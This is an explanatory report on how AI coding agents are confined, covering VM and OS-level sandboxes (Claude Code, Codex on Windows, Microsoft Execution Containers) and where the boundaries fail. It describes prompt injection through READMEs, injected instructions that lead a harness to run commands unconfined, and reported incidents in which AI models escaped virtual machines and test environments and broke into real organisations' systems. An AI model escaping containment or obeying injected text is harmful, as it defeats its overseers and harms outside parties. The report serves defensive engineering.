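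The guest's memory is usually a larger overhead than the monitor's 3 MB. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)*, describe the system in which the Chinese company DeepSeek trains and tests AI agents. One of its servers can hold up to 3,200 containers but only 800 microVMs. The containers and microVMs do different jobs, so the boundary may not account for the whole difference. A guest can also add to the overhead by not promptly returning memory it has finished with. In tests on a set of agent tasks, *ParaCell* (2026) found that with one existing method of reclaiming memory, the host set aside 35.8% more memory than the guest was using. ParaCell's design, in which the guest cooperates more closely with the host, reduced the excess to 0.2%.

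### A disposable Windows desktop

Windows includes a virtual machine for people who want to try a suspicious program. Microsoft's *Windows Sandbox* describes a fresh Windows desktop that opens in a few seconds and runs a separate kernel, isolated by Microsoft's hypervisor. Closing the sandbox deletes everything inside. Since Windows 11 22H2, data survives a restart made from within the sandbox, because some programs need to restart Windows to finish installing.

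Windows Sandbox comes with the Pro, Enterprise and Education editions of Windows but not with Home, which leaves out many home users. According to Microsoft, it needs at least 4 GB of memory and two processor cores, and only one instance can run at a time. Programs installed on the host are not available inside the sandbox, so it is better suited to an installer from an unknown source than to a coding agent, which needs the developer's tools.

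Network access is on by default, so a hostile program could contact other computers on Ana's home or office network. For untrusted files, Microsoft recommends turning network access off and sharing the necessary folder as read-only.

### Claude Cowork

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses a virtual machine for Claude Cowork, an agent for office work. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can ask a developer to approve a command, but many office workers cannot judge whether a command is safe. *How we contain Claude across products* explains that the company therefore wanted a boundary that did not depend on the user's judgement.

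The virtual machine runs Linux on top of the hypervisor macOS or Windows provides. On the host's disk, it can access only the workspace folder the user selects and a folder of Claude's settings. Workspace folders can be read-only, writable, or writable without permission to delete. The user's credentials stay in the host's keychain, its protected store for passwords, and the virtual machine gets a token with limited rights for that session. Anthropic can cancel this token without cancelling the user's login.

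At first, the guest also ran the agent's control loop, which sends requests to the model and carries out the actions it chooses. No process outside the guest could grant an exception to the boundary, so a malicious instruction could not trigger one. But Cowork stopped working altogether whenever the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the loop to the host and left code execution in the guest, so that Claude could still answer the user and help find the fault.

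Anthropic considers the effect on security minimal, because the virtual machine still controls the files and network available to the code that Claude runs. That argument doesn't cover the loop, which now handles untrusted text on the host. Anthropic also moved local tool servers, the programs that connect Claude to things such as databases, out of the guest. Some had to work with programs on the host anyway. These servers are now treated like any other software the user installs, and the virtual machine doesn't protect against a flaw in one of them.

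The boundary also kept companies' security software from observing Cowork's activity. Such software normally monitors the processes and files on a computer for signs of an attack, but from the host Cowork appeared only as a single hypervisor process. Administrators can retrieve logs of Cowork's activity afterwards, which Anthropic acknowledges is not the same as live monitoring. A company that relies on live monitoring therefore gives up some ability to detect an attack in return for containing it.

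### SideKernel and the people who run no sandbox

*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) presents a microVM for coding agents on Apple computers. When a developer starts SideKernel in a project folder, it boots a small Linux guest through Apple's virtualization software and gives the guest read and write access to that folder. The agent can ask for another file, but the user has to approve the request on the host.

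After the first login, Claude's credentials stay outside the guest, and a small program on the host adds them to the agent's requests. The user can block all of the guest's network access except the connection to Claude, but cannot yet allow selected other sites. SideKernel automatically makes servers in the guest reachable from the host, which is convenient for testing a website but could let a malicious agent offer the user a harmful one. Since the guest runs Linux, the agent cannot test native Mac applications in it.

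Prasakis compared SideKernel with four similar products in 23 tests of file sharing, networking and setup. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each passed 19, and the other three passed 12 each. A product passed a test if it had a built-in feature for the task, however awkward. The tests did not measure speed, memory use or resistance to attack, and SideKernel has had no formal security review. Prasakis developed one of the products and ran all the tests, although fixed criteria limited the room for favouritism.

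The choice of tests was based on an online survey of 80 people, recruited through professional contacts, a startup community in Zurich, and forums and chat channels at Georgia Tech. Of the 68 who used AI coding agents, 26 (38%) were running them in a sandbox, 7 had stopped, and 35 had never used a sandbox. Of those 35, 21 had never considered using one. People who had tried a sandbox complained most often about networking, setting up their tools again and sharing files.

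The sample of 68 people was not random, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. A third of the agent users worked in cybersecurity, so Prasakis expects the true share to be lower. However, seven of the people who had "never" used a sandbox said the one built into their agent was sufficient, and counting them as sandbox users would raise the share to 49%. The survey is better evidence of why people avoid sandboxes than of how many people avoid them.

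### When the extra kernel is worth its cost

The case for a virtual machine is clearest when strangers share a computer. *Tide* (2026) reports that hosted agent platforms give each agent its own microVM because one server works for many customers, and a flaw in a shared kernel could expose them to one another. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) extends the argument to any agent that runs code it has generated, since an attacker may have influenced that code. A separate kernel also helps when a program needs administrator rights, for example to install system packages, because it can have those rights inside the guest without having them on the host.

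A virtual machine can be too much overhead for a short task on one person's computer. Wang and Zheng argue that this is true of preparing a container or microVM for a Python script that runs for 50 milliseconds. DeepSeek also varies isolation by task, running ordinary programming tasks in containers, security-sensitive ones in microVMs, and those that need a complete operating system or graphics in full virtual machines.

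A virtual machine protects only what stays outside it. If Ana shares her whole home folder with the virtual machine and allows writing, a hostile program can read her tax records and delete her photos without attacking the hypervisor. Sharing one project folder is much safer, but the program could still alter the project's build script. When Ana later runs the script on the host, it has all of her rights.

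Read-only sharing prevents this, but a coding agent has to deliver its changes. *Tracekit Box* (2026) describes a Firecracker sandbox that decides separately whether to return each changed file to the host. Ana could do much the same by giving the agent a copy of the project and reviewing the changes before she runs anything.

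## How are the commands of AI coding agents confined on a user's own computer?

Many developers would rather have the agent use the project folder, compilers and settings already on their computer than move their work into a virtual machine. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex therefore run directly on the user's system and confine their commands with operating system mechanisms such as Seatbelt, bubblewrap and restricted tokens.

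The language model usually runs in a data centre, while the agent's control loop runs on the user's computer, in a program called the harness. The commands that the harness starts have all the user's rights unless something restricts them.

### Why an agent is harder to confine than a document viewer

Janus could confine Ghostview with a short policy because people could work out in advance what displaying a page requires, but what a coding agent needs depends on the task. Suppose Ana asks her agent why the tests for her web shop are failing. The agent may search the code, start a compiler, and fetch a missing library with a package manager, a tool that downloads and installs other people's code. It may then start a local web server and run the tests against it. The next day's task may need a different programming language and different tools.

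The earlier shortcuts for writing policies do not help much with coding agents, because MAPbox relied on programs that fell into known classes and Systrace on a training run that resembled later use. Forbidding particular programs does not help much either, because a shell can start any other program and a compiler can create new ones.

An attacker can also influence the agent while it works. A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as text in the same input, and it cannot reliably tell them apart. In a prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in text that the agent will read, such as a web page or the README file that introduces a software project. If the model follows them, the agent acts on the attacker's behalf with the user's rights. Anthropic points out that such a README can pass a malware scan because it need not contain malicious code.

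A hostile PostScript document had to contain a program, but with an agent, ordinary English is enough.

Training makes models more resistant to prompt injection but does not make them immune. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.7, an earlier model, on a benchmark from the company Gray Swan. About 0.1% of single attempts succeeded. When attackers could make 100 attempts and adapt them, they succeeded in 5% to 6% of cases. Anthropic concludes that defences in the model are not enough, and that limits on the agent's environment must contain the attacks that get through.

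An agent can also do harm without any attacker, by misreading the task or by carrying out a request that the user doesn't realise is destructive. According to Anthropic, more capable models make fewer obvious mistakes but are better at finding ways around restrictions that nobody thought to write down.

### Approval fatigue

At first, Claude Code dealt with these risks by asking the user for approval before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. It could read files without asking.

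Users approved about 93% of the requests. Most of these may well have been harmless, so the high rate does not prove that users were careless, but Anthropic found that the more requests people saw, the less attention they paid to each one. This effect, known as approval fatigue, appeared within weeks of the launch. Experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupted the agent more often while it was working. Anthropic doubts that such supervision will remain effective as agents write longer commands and people run several agents at once.

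One response was to have a second model approve commands. Claude Code's auto mode does this with a classifier, which blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of "overeager" actions, which go further than the user wanted. Anthropic therefore describes it as a layer to use inside a sandbox, not a replacement for one.

The other response was the sandbox itself, which reduced permission prompts by 84%. At that rate, an agent that would have interrupted Ana 50 times in a day would interrupt her about eight times. She may read the remaining prompts more carefully, but the figure does not measure how many harmful actions the sandbox stopped.

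### Claude Code's rules for files and the network

Claude Code's sandbox uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. It also works in version 2 of the Windows Subsystem for Linux (WSL), which runs Linux programs on a Windows computer. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* gives the default rules:

- **Reading:** A command can read the whole computer, except for folders that the user or an administrator has excluded.
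- **Writing:** It can change files only in the folder where the user started Claude Code and the folders inside it.
- **Network:** It can reach only approved domains, through a proxy that runs outside the sandbox. A request for a new domain normally leads to a prompt.

The kernel applies these rules to every program that a command starts, so a package's installation script cannot edit Ana's shell settings, even if she has never looked at the script.

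The reading rule allows much more than least privilege would. It saves Ana from listing every compiler and settings file her tools use, but it also lets a hijacked command read her tax return and the keys she uses to log in to servers. Only the network rule then stops the command from sending them elsewhere. The network rule depends on the writing rule, because a command that could change system files might use them to regain network access. Anthropic therefore warns that a sandbox needs limits on both files and network access to be effective.

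Ana can tighten the reading rule by blocking everything in her home folder except the project. She would then have to add exceptions for any tool that keeps its settings in the home folder.

The proxy allows or blocks each connection based on the name of the site that a program requests. It does not decrypt the traffic, so it cannot inspect what a command sends to an approved site.

In May 2026, Claude Code's sandbox was off by default, and users turned it on with the command `/sandbox`. They could choose between two modes, which placed the same limits on sandboxed commands. In one, Claude Code ran these commands without asking, and in the other it still asked about each one. Even in the first mode, it asked before running a command to delete the home folder or another critical folder.

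If the sandbox cannot start, for example because bubblewrap is missing, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without it. This keeps the agent usable, but a user who overlooks the warning may wrongly believe that the sandbox is protecting her. Organisations that require the sandbox can change a setting so that Claude Code does not run commands without it. On Ubuntu 24.04 and later, the user also has to install an AppArmor profile that lets bubblewrap create user namespaces.

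Some commands, such as Docker, do not work under these rules. Anthropic suggests adding Docker to a list of programs that run outside the sandbox. When another command fails because of the limits, the agent can rerun it without the sandbox if the user approves, unless an administrator has disabled this option. While the option is available, a harness outside the sandbox can make exceptions, and Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive injected instruction or a tired user's approval can lead it to run a command unconfined. The first version of Claude Cowork avoided this by keeping the whole agent inside its virtual machine.

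Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start. The built-in tools for reading and editing files follow Claude Code's permission rules instead. When Claude controls the screen, it works on the user's real desktop, and the user approves each application.

### The Windows mechanisms that OpenAI rejected

Codex has similar defaults. It can read files almost anywhere, write only in the workspace and use the internet only if the user allows it. Its sandbox still uses Seatbelt on macOS but switched to bubblewrap on Linux in version 0.115, according to *Windows*, OpenAI's guide to running Codex on that system. Windows had no comparable tool that could enforce these rules on an arbitrary command.

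*Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* (Wiesen, May 2026) describes how OpenAI built its own sandbox for Codex on Windows. In September 2025, Windows users had to either approve nearly every command, including those that only read files, or give Codex full access.

OpenAI considered three existing Windows mechanisms. One of them, AppContainer, provided strong isolation, but Microsoft had designed it for applications whose needs are known exactly in advance. Codex runs shells, Python, package managers, build tools, the version control program Git and any other program the model calls, so Wiesen concluded that AppContainer suited a much narrower class of programs.

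Windows Sandbox can run almost any program, but its disposable desktop lacks the user's files and tools, so OpenAI would have had to set up each desktop and connect it to the host. Another drawback was that Windows Home does not include Windows Sandbox.

OpenAI could have run Codex's commands at low integrity and given the workspace a low label, so that the commands could write there and almost nowhere else. This would not have required administrator rights. But integrity levels would then no longer have stopped other low-integrity processes on the computer from writing to the workspace. A program that Ana had put at low integrity because she distrusted it might have been able to change her source code. Wiesen preferred permissions that applied only to Codex's sandbox.

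### The first version, which needed no administrator

OpenAI's first version combined a write-restricted token with a custom security identifier (SID) called *sandbox-write*. Windows lets a program create a SID that belongs to no user or group and put it in access control lists.

During setup, Codex gave the security identifier (SID) *sandbox-write* permission to write, execute and delete in the workspace and any other folder the user had chosen. It then denied that SID write access to the workspace's `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` folders. Commands ran as the real user, but with a write-restricted token whose restricting SIDs were *sandbox-write*, the current logon session and Everyone. Windows therefore allowed a write only if both the user and at least one of those three SIDs had permission. Existing tools could still read their files as usual.

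Changing the policy was slower on Windows than on macOS, where Codex can generate a new Seatbelt profile. On Windows, Codex had to edit the access control lists of real folders, which could take a long time in a large workspace. These edits left permanent entries on the user's disk, but the entries didn't affect other programs because nothing else used the SID.

The network limits were the main weakness. Windows Firewall could have blocked connections, but setting up its rules generally requires administrator rights, which OpenAI did not want to require. Codex instead changed the environment variables that many tools read. It set their web proxy to an address on the user's own computer where no program was listening, and it made Git's connections over SSH, a protocol for secure remote access, fail immediately. It also placed dummy versions of the SSH programs where commands would find them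 before the real ones.

These changes stopped many ordinary tools, so a Git download or package installation would fail and Codex could ask the user for approval. But a program can ignore environment variables and open a connection itself. Hostile code could easily do this, as could a harmless program with its own network code. Wiesen called the limits "advisory" and considered them too risky.

Even with administrator rights, OpenAI could not have applied a suitable firewall rule to this version, because Windows Firewall cannot select processes by the restricting SIDs in their tokens. A rule for `codex.exe` would not have covered the programs that Codex starts. A rule for `python.exe` would have blocked every Python program Ana runs from the network, and a rule for her account would have blocked her browser too. Blocking a port would not have worked either, since the aim was to stop all outgoing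 connections, but only from sandboxed commands.

### The redesign with two local accounts

OpenAI dropped the requirement that no administrator be involved and ran the commands under separate Windows accounts. Its setup program creates two accounts, CodexSandboxOffline and CodexSandboxOnline. The firewall blocks all outgoing connections from the first but does not restrict the second. The commands still have write-restricted tokens with the same three kinds of restricting SID, so the rules for writing are largely unchanged.

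The setup program needs an administrator's approval. It encrypts the new accounts' passwords, stores them where those accounts cannot read them, and creates or checks the firewall rules.

Using separate sandbox accounts made reading files more complicated. In the first version, commands ran as Ana and could read whatever she could. A new account normally cannot open another user's home folder, so many tools would have failed. The setup program gives the sandbox accounts permission to read Ana's home folder and the main Windows and program folders where they lack it. The program does this in the background because it can take a while. Wiesen describes the list of folders as a best effort. If a command still cannot read a folder it needs, the user can add that folder for the current session.

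Codex needs an extra program to start a command as another user. It could log in to the sandbox account and create a restricted token for it, but Windows did not reliably let Codex, running as Ana, start a process with that token. OpenAI therefore wrote a small command runner, which Codex starts under the sandbox account with an ordinary token. The runner then makes a restricted copy of its own token and starts the command with it.

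OpenAI also kept the setup program separate from Codex, so Codex can run without administrator rights and a slow setup can continue after Codex closes.

### One command, three requests

Suppose Ana's workspace is `C:\Users\ana\shop`, and Codex runs a Python script that updates the shop's price list. The script also tries to change Git's settings and to send the prices to a server. Ana has not allowed network access.

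| | First version | Redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Account that runs the script | Ana | CodexSandboxOffline |
| Write to `prices.csv` | Allowed, because the file admits both Ana and *sandbox-write* | Allowed, because the file admits both the sandbox account and *sandbox-write* |
| Write to `.git\config` | Refused, because the folder denies *sandbox-write* | Refused for the same reason |
| Connect to the server | Fails if the script follows the proxy settings, but succeeds if it ignores them | The firewall blocks it either way |

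Both versions apply the same checks to the script's writes. The `.git` folder needs special protection because it holds the project's history and can also hold scripts that Git runs automatically. If the agent could plant such a script, the script might later run with all of Ana's rights when she used Git outside the sandbox. The protection also makes an ordinary Git commit fail inside the sandbox, because recording a new version of the project requires writing to `.git`.

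In the redesign, the outcome of a network request depends on the account, which the script cannot change, instead of on how the script was written, as in the first version.

In both versions, the script can read Ana's files, including her tax return. The redesign allows this because the setup program gives the sandbox accounts access to her home folder. As with Claude Code, the network limit keeps the script from sending the files' contents elsewhere. The firewall rule blocks either all of an account's outgoing connections or none, so it no longer protects Ana if she lets a command run with network access. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026), a more recent OpenAI article from November, lists a network proxy among the sandbox's components.

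### Where the Codex sandbox falls back

The first version is still in use as a fallback. OpenAI calls it the "unelevated" sandbox and the stronger redesign the "elevated" one, after the Windows term for running with administrator rights. Setting up the elevated sandbox can fail if the user declines the administrator prompt, or if a company's policy forbids new local accounts, firewall changes or the kind of logon the accounts need. Codex may then switch to the unelevated sandbox, which OpenAI recommends only until the company's IT department can fix the problem.

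Employees with tightly managed computers may therefore end up with the weaker network limits. Goldberg and colleagues wanted a sandbox that people could use without an administrator, and on Windows that still means giving up the stronger network limits. Both versions normally use a private desktop, as Chromium's renderers do.

Another gap is that a command may be able to write to a folder outside the workspace if that folder lets Everyone write, because Everyone is one of the restricting SIDs. OpenAI says the sandbox cannot fully protect such folders. Codex warns about them, and the user can then remove Everyone's write permission.

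Wiesen explains the reasons for each part of the design but reports no speed measurements or tests by outside attackers. The design's use of established Windows checks is a strength. But its setup program and command runner are new code that handles passwords and permissions, and Anthropic found that such custom parts in its own products failed more often than the standard mechanisms around them.

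### Microsoft Execution Containers

OpenAI had to assemble its sandbox from several Windows features, and every other agent maker had to do the same. In June 2026, Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) introduced Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), a software library that does much of this work for them. MXC became generally available on 7 October, according to CodeReport Global's *Microsoft MXC 1.0* (2026).

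A developer who uses MXC writes a policy that specifies which folders a program may read or change, what network access it gets, and whether it may use resources such as the clipboard. MXC then translates the policy into the controls of a particular container. The same policy format works on Windows, Linux and macOS. Developers can confine a single command, a plug-in or the whole agent.

*Microsoft Execution Containers*, Microsoft's October announcement, gives the example of an agent that has to change a website's code. The agent may also need to read the live server's settings to understand how the site runs, but it might decide that changing them is the quickest way to finish the task, which could break the site. Under MXC, the developer can make the code writable and the settings read-only. Microsoft's principle is that "An agent cannot be its own security authority", so the policy stays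 outside the agent's control, and neither the model nor the code it writes can add permissions.

MXC offers several kinds of container:

| Container | What separates the program from the user | Intended use |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Restrictions on an ordinary process, using bubblewrap on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS | Commands and generated code that must start quickly |
| Session | A separate Windows account and session, with its own desktop, clipboard and input | Long-running agents, or many processes working together |
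| Linux container | A container inside WSL | Tools made for Linux |
| MicroVM | A separate kernel and a hypervisor | Sensitive data or untrusted outside code |

Process isolation is closest to what Claude Code and Codex do. Microsoft recommends it for coding agents because developers wait for each command to finish. Microsoft concedes that it may be "overly limiting" for agents that have many long-running processes or need a desktop.

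Session isolation, like OpenAI's redesign, runs the agent under its own account. This controls access and lets Windows record which actions came from the agent and which from the person. Session isolation also stops the agent from imitating windows on the user's desktop or sending keystrokes to them. In June, Microsoft planned to start by supporting only sessions without an interactive desktop.

### Gaps in the preview and in version 1.0

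Microsoft warned in its documentation for the June preview that some policies were too permissive and that "no MXC profiles should be treated as security boundaries currently". On Windows, developers could not yet exclude a folder inside a permitted one, as OpenAI had done with `.git`, or limit a program's connections to chosen hosts. Microsoft also listed a general switch for outgoing connections as missing on Windows.

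Version 1.0 changed the interface, and its policies can deny outgoing connections by default. However, the containers do not all enforce the same rules, according to CodeReport Global's October summary of Microsoft's documentation. MXC can check whether it runs on a computer, but a developer has to test whether the chosen container applies each part of the policy. The microVMs offer the strongest boundary but were still experimental. The Windows process container requires Windows 11 24H2 or later. An audit mode helps find faults in a policy, but it turns off the sandbox's protection, so it is suitable only for trusted programs.

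*Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026) reported in October that company administrators would "soon" be able to manage the process containers through Intune, Microsoft's service for managing company computers.

### What remains of the objection to AppContainer

The default process container on Windows builds on AppContainer, which OpenAI had rejected as too narrow. Microsoft mostly made it easier to use. The developer supplies a list of folders when starting each command, rather than arranging the container's access to each file, and the list can change from one command to the next. The June preview also included functions that automatically added the locations of installed tools and temporary files to this list. If a process container is still too narrow, the developer can move to a session or a virtual machine and keep the same kind of policy.

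But a person or program still has to know what the command will need. Suppose a package manager keeps its settings in Ana's home folder. Codex's own sandbox lets the package manager read them, because it restricts writing but allows commands to read almost everything. An AppContainer blocks both reading and writing by default, so the package manager cannot read its settings unless the policy includes them. That default also keeps a hijacked command from reading Ana's tax return. AppContainer therefore protects privacy better, but Codex's sandbox works better when a command's needs are hard to predict.

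MXC tries to make failures caused by an incomplete policy less disruptive. According to Millward, an agent can explain that it lacks a permission and, where the system supports it, request one from the user or an administrator. But frequent requests will bring back the problem with Claude Code's prompts, which users had learned to approve without much thought.

Coding agents have nonetheless begun to use MXC. GitHub's Copilot CLI had adopted MXC's process isolation by June, which suggests that AppContainer can now support at least some of the work coding agents do. Millward lists Codex among the agents that support MXC in October, and Claude Code among those expected to follow. OpenAI may still object to AppContainer, since MXC also offers containers that do not depend on it.

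Another approach is to run only the commands in a small Linux system and leave the agent where it is. Willison (2026), in *External sandboxes for coding agents*, presented three prototypes in November, built on WebAssembly, Apple's containers and the QEMU virtual machine. They work with the agents Claude Code, Codex and Pi, and commands can access only the folders and hosts that the user has allowed. A developer can therefore change agents and keep the same sandbox. The tools inside it can come with the Linux system instead of from the user's disk. As with SideKernel, commands in a Linux system cannot test a native Windows or Mac application.

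## Where does the boundary itself break?

Every sandbox depends on code or settings outside it. If any of these are faulty, a hijacked program can escape and reach things its policy forbids, whereas a program in a sound sandbox can only misuse what the policy allows. The table shows which code or settings each design depends on.

| Part at fault | Designs that depend on it |
|---|---|
| The host's kernel | Containers, bubblewrap, Landlock, seccomp, Seatbelt, AppContainer, Chromium's renderers |
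| A broker or similar helper | Ostia, Chromium, Sandlock |
| The hypervisor and virtual devices | Windows Sandbox, Claude Cowork and other virtual machines, including Firecracker |
| Software inserted by other companies | Process sandboxes, mainly on Windows |
| The configuration | All of them |

### The host's kernel

A flaw in the kernel can defeat several of these mechanisms at once, because the same kernel enforces them all. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reviews the zero-day vulnerabilities of 2025, flaws that attackers used before a public patch existed. All the browser sandbox escapes it examines exploited the particular operating system or hardware underneath the browser. Some escapes in 2021 and 2023 instead used flaws in the sandbox itself.

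The distinction is not always clear. One of the 2025 escapes, on Windows, also depended on a missing check in Chrome's own message handling. Others went through graphics libraries in Chrome's GPU process, which has no sandbox on Android.

Developers have responded mostly by limiting how much of the kernel a sandboxed program can reach, using seccomp filters on Linux and blocking win32k calls on Windows. A virtual machine puts a second kernel between the program and the host kernel. A WebAssembly module can reach the kernel only by escaping its runtime or through functions that the host program provides.

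### The broker and its messages

A broker has rights that the sandboxed process lacks, so an attacker who can mislead the broker does not need a kernel flaw to get past the sandbox. In early 2026, Google's Chrome team used AI to search the browser's code and found a way for a hijacked renderer to make the browser process read local files. The flaw had been there for more than 13 years, according to Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026). People had checked this message channel for a long time without finding the flaw, although such a channel may well be easier to check than a browser engine, as Chromium's developers argue.

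SecurityWeek reported that in 2025 Google paid a researcher $250,000, its maximum reward for an escape from Chrome's sandbox, for finding a flaw in the system that carries these messages. Google fixed the flaw in Chrome 136.

Google now encourages developers to write down which data each component should not trust, so that its AI tools can look for code that trusts such data anyway. The tools also examine every proposed change to Chrome. In May 2026 they stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities of all kinds from reaching users.

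### Virtual devices

Code on the host has to handle whatever a virtual machine sends to its virtual disk, network card or display. In August 2026, Dinaburg reported for the security company Trail of Bits that an AI model had escaped from a virtual machine when asked to (*VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*).

Dinaburg concludes that people can no longer assume an ordinary virtual machine will contain a sufficiently advanced agent, and advises treating such an agent like a skilled and patient human attacker. Schneier (2026) endorses this in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* and quotes Trail of Bits' judgement that an off-the-shelf virtual machine has too much attack surface. Even a harmless feature such as a display adds to it.

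The test covered one developer's computer and one widely used type of virtual machine, and the agent's control loop ran on the host. It shows that a model can find such an escape, but not how often models would succeed elsewhere. Ana's coding agent has no instruction to escape while it repairs her web shop, but a prompt injection could add one.

Edera's *"Isolation" isn't a security property. It's a spectrum* replied that the finding supports what the company had long argued. Edera sells isolation products, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but virtual machines do differ greatly in how much they expose to attack. InfoQ's *Repeated VM Escapes By GPT-5.6-Cyber Based Agents* (2026) noted that Firecracker, which has few virtual devices, provided some containment, though vulnerabilities remained. It concluded that hosts need virtualization with a minimal attack surface and fast patching.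 A model can get through a boundary only if there is a flaw to use, so the finding is as much a reason to look for flaws as to distrust virtual machines.

### Software that other companies insert

According to the Chromium project, when an antivirus or other product inserts a library into a sandboxed process, the library at best malfunctions and at worst opens a back door to other processes or the user's files.

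Chromium turns off several older Windows features for inserting code into processes and relies on Code Integrity Guard, which blocks unsigned libraries. This rule applies to renderers from the moment they start. Other sandboxed processes get it only after starting up, so unsigned libraries can load for a short time before then. The rule doesn't stop malware that already controls the computer, and Chromium makes no promises in that case.

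### Wrong configuration

Even the best sandbox fails if permissions on the system are too loose. Chromium's sandbox on Windows assumes that every critical file or other object has an access control list. For much the same reason, Codex warns about folders that everyone can write to. These mistakes are hard to notice because the sandboxed program usually works normally.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes a mistake of this type. Anthropic was testing how well Claude models could break into simulated computers, in environments run by an outside firm, Irregular. Claude was told that it had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, it did, and in three incidents it broke into the systems of real organisations.

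Anthropic found these incidents in six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed. The earliest dated from April, and the two organisations the company had managed to reach had not noticed anything. Anthropic thinks testing every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs during the tests would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

### Were the other test incidents also misconfigurations?

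Anthropic had started its review because of an incident at OpenAI, and Meta confirmed another in early August. Xinhua's *Why U.S. AI models keep "breaking out"* (2026) described the shared problem as a technical misconfiguration that could turn a simulated attack into a real one. That description fits Anthropic's case but leaves out the main cause of OpenAI's.

According to OpenAI's technical report, its test containers were not supposed to reach the public internet, but they could get software packages from an internal service that was connected to it. This made the service a kind of broker. In July, agents used previously unknown flaws in the service to get online, then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. In its own report, Anthropic draws the same contrast between OpenAI's models, which exploited a new flaw, and Claude, which went through an open path.

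OpenAI's arrangements made matters worse. Many test runs shared one set of credentials for the package service. When a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 19 July, agents also escaped from a container through a kernel flaw that was already public.

OpenAI then required microVMs for this type of work, initially blocked all outgoing connections, and removed the package service from the environment. It had also paused a different, unreleased model that had escaped a sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

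The UK's AI Security Institute counted 19 actions that went beyond the limits of its tests. Xinhua reported that two of the seven models tested took all 19. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off some safeguards, so the models could get online without breaking a boundary.

### What the rewards measure

Google's payments to researchers give some idea of how hard it is to escape from Chrome's sandbox. SecurityWeek's *Google Paid Out $17 Million in Bug Bounty Rewards in 2025* reports that Chrome accounted for over $3.7 million of the total, including $250,000 rewards for attacks that began with a web page and ended outside the sandbox. If Google had spent all the Chrome money on such rewards, it would have paid for about 15 attacks.

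The payments prove that outsiders can find complete escapes and suggest that researchers report few of them, but they do not show how many exist. A finder may sell an escape to someone else, and Google sets the price by the report's value to the company as well as the work that went into it.

Rewards from different years are also hard to compare. By March 2026, Google had received more Chrome bug reports than in all of 2025, as AI tools made flaws easier to find. It changed its programme to favour flaws that its own tools miss. The maximum for a complete attack stayed at $250,000, but payments for individual bugs may fall, according to SecurityWeek. Such a drop would not mean that the sandbox had become stronger.

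### What the attack counts measure

Charrier and colleagues counted 90 exploited zero-days in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. Operating systems accounted for 39 of the 90, and browsers for less than 10%, a record low. Google's analysts take this as a sign that browser defences are working. They add that attackers have become better at hiding, which would also lower the count.

Stronger sandboxes can increase the total number of zero-days used. Ten attacks that need one flaw each use ten zero-days, but if a better sandbox forces each attacker to combine three flaws, the same ten attacks use up to 30. Charrier and colleagues cite longer chains of flaws as one reason mobile zero-days rose from 9 in 2024 to 15 in 2025.

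The low figure for browsers may not have lasted. *Chrome Update Patches Exploited XML Zero-Day, Eighth This Year* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Google had patched eight exploited zero-days in Chrome in 2026 by 10 November. The 2025 figure for all browsers was less than 10% of 90, or at most eight, so Chrome alone had already matched or passed it, provided that both counts classify flaws in the same way.

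At least one of the eight exploited flaws was not a sandbox escape. *Google Releases Patch for Chrome Vulnerability Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reported that a flaw Google patched in June let an attacker run code inside the sandbox. The attacker would have needed another flaw to get out. The count also doesn't measure how many attacks the sandbox stopped, since an attacker who gets stuck in a renderer may leave no evidence.

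### Faster patches

Chromium's source code is public, so attackers can study a fix and exploit the flaw against people who have not yet received the update. In July 2026, Google was moving to a major Chrome release every two weeks with weekly security updates, and was testing two security updates a week. It can usually prepare and release a fix in a day or two, but the fix takes effect only when the user restarts the browser. Google is therefore working on a way to replace renderers and other background processes one at a time while the browser stays open.

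Chrome 149 and 150 together fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 versions combined. This is good evidence that Google can fix flaws quickly, but weaker evidence that users are safer, because nobody knows how many remain and attackers can also use AI to search for them.

Patching also has limits, however promptly it is done. Dinaburg found that some fixes had not reached the packages for the test computer's Linux distribution, but newer software also failed to contain the model. OpenAI blocked the known flaws in its package service on 5 and 6 July, and agents began using a different flaw on 8 July.

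### Less reachable code

The evidence that a smaller attack surface helps is mostly indirect. Firecracker's partial success fits the idea, but one set of tests isn't enough to tell how much of the difference came from having fewer devices. OpenAI certainly closed that route when it removed the package service, but its tests had relied on the service to install software.

Google is trying to reduce the number of flaws in code that has to stay reachable. About 97% of Chrome's own code now passes strict compiler checks for unsafe memory access. Chrome's developers also follow a "Rule of Two": code should not combine all three of untrusted input, a memory-unsafe language and high privileges. Google wants to use Rust to satisfy this rule, so that new components can run in the browser process without a sandbox. This avoids the overhead of an extra process but gives up a layer of protection against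 mistakes that Rust does not prevent.

### Layers that fail independently

OpenAI concluded from its incident that no single control is fully reliable, and that each security aim needs several overlapping, independent controls. Their independence matters as much as their number. If two layers each stop 90% of attacks and fail independently, only 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of attacks get through both. But if both layers rely on the same kernel, and 5% of attacks use a kernel flaw that defeats both, at least 5% get through. Adding Landlock to a seccomp filter helps against many mistakes, but both stop protecting Ana if an attacker takes over her kernel.

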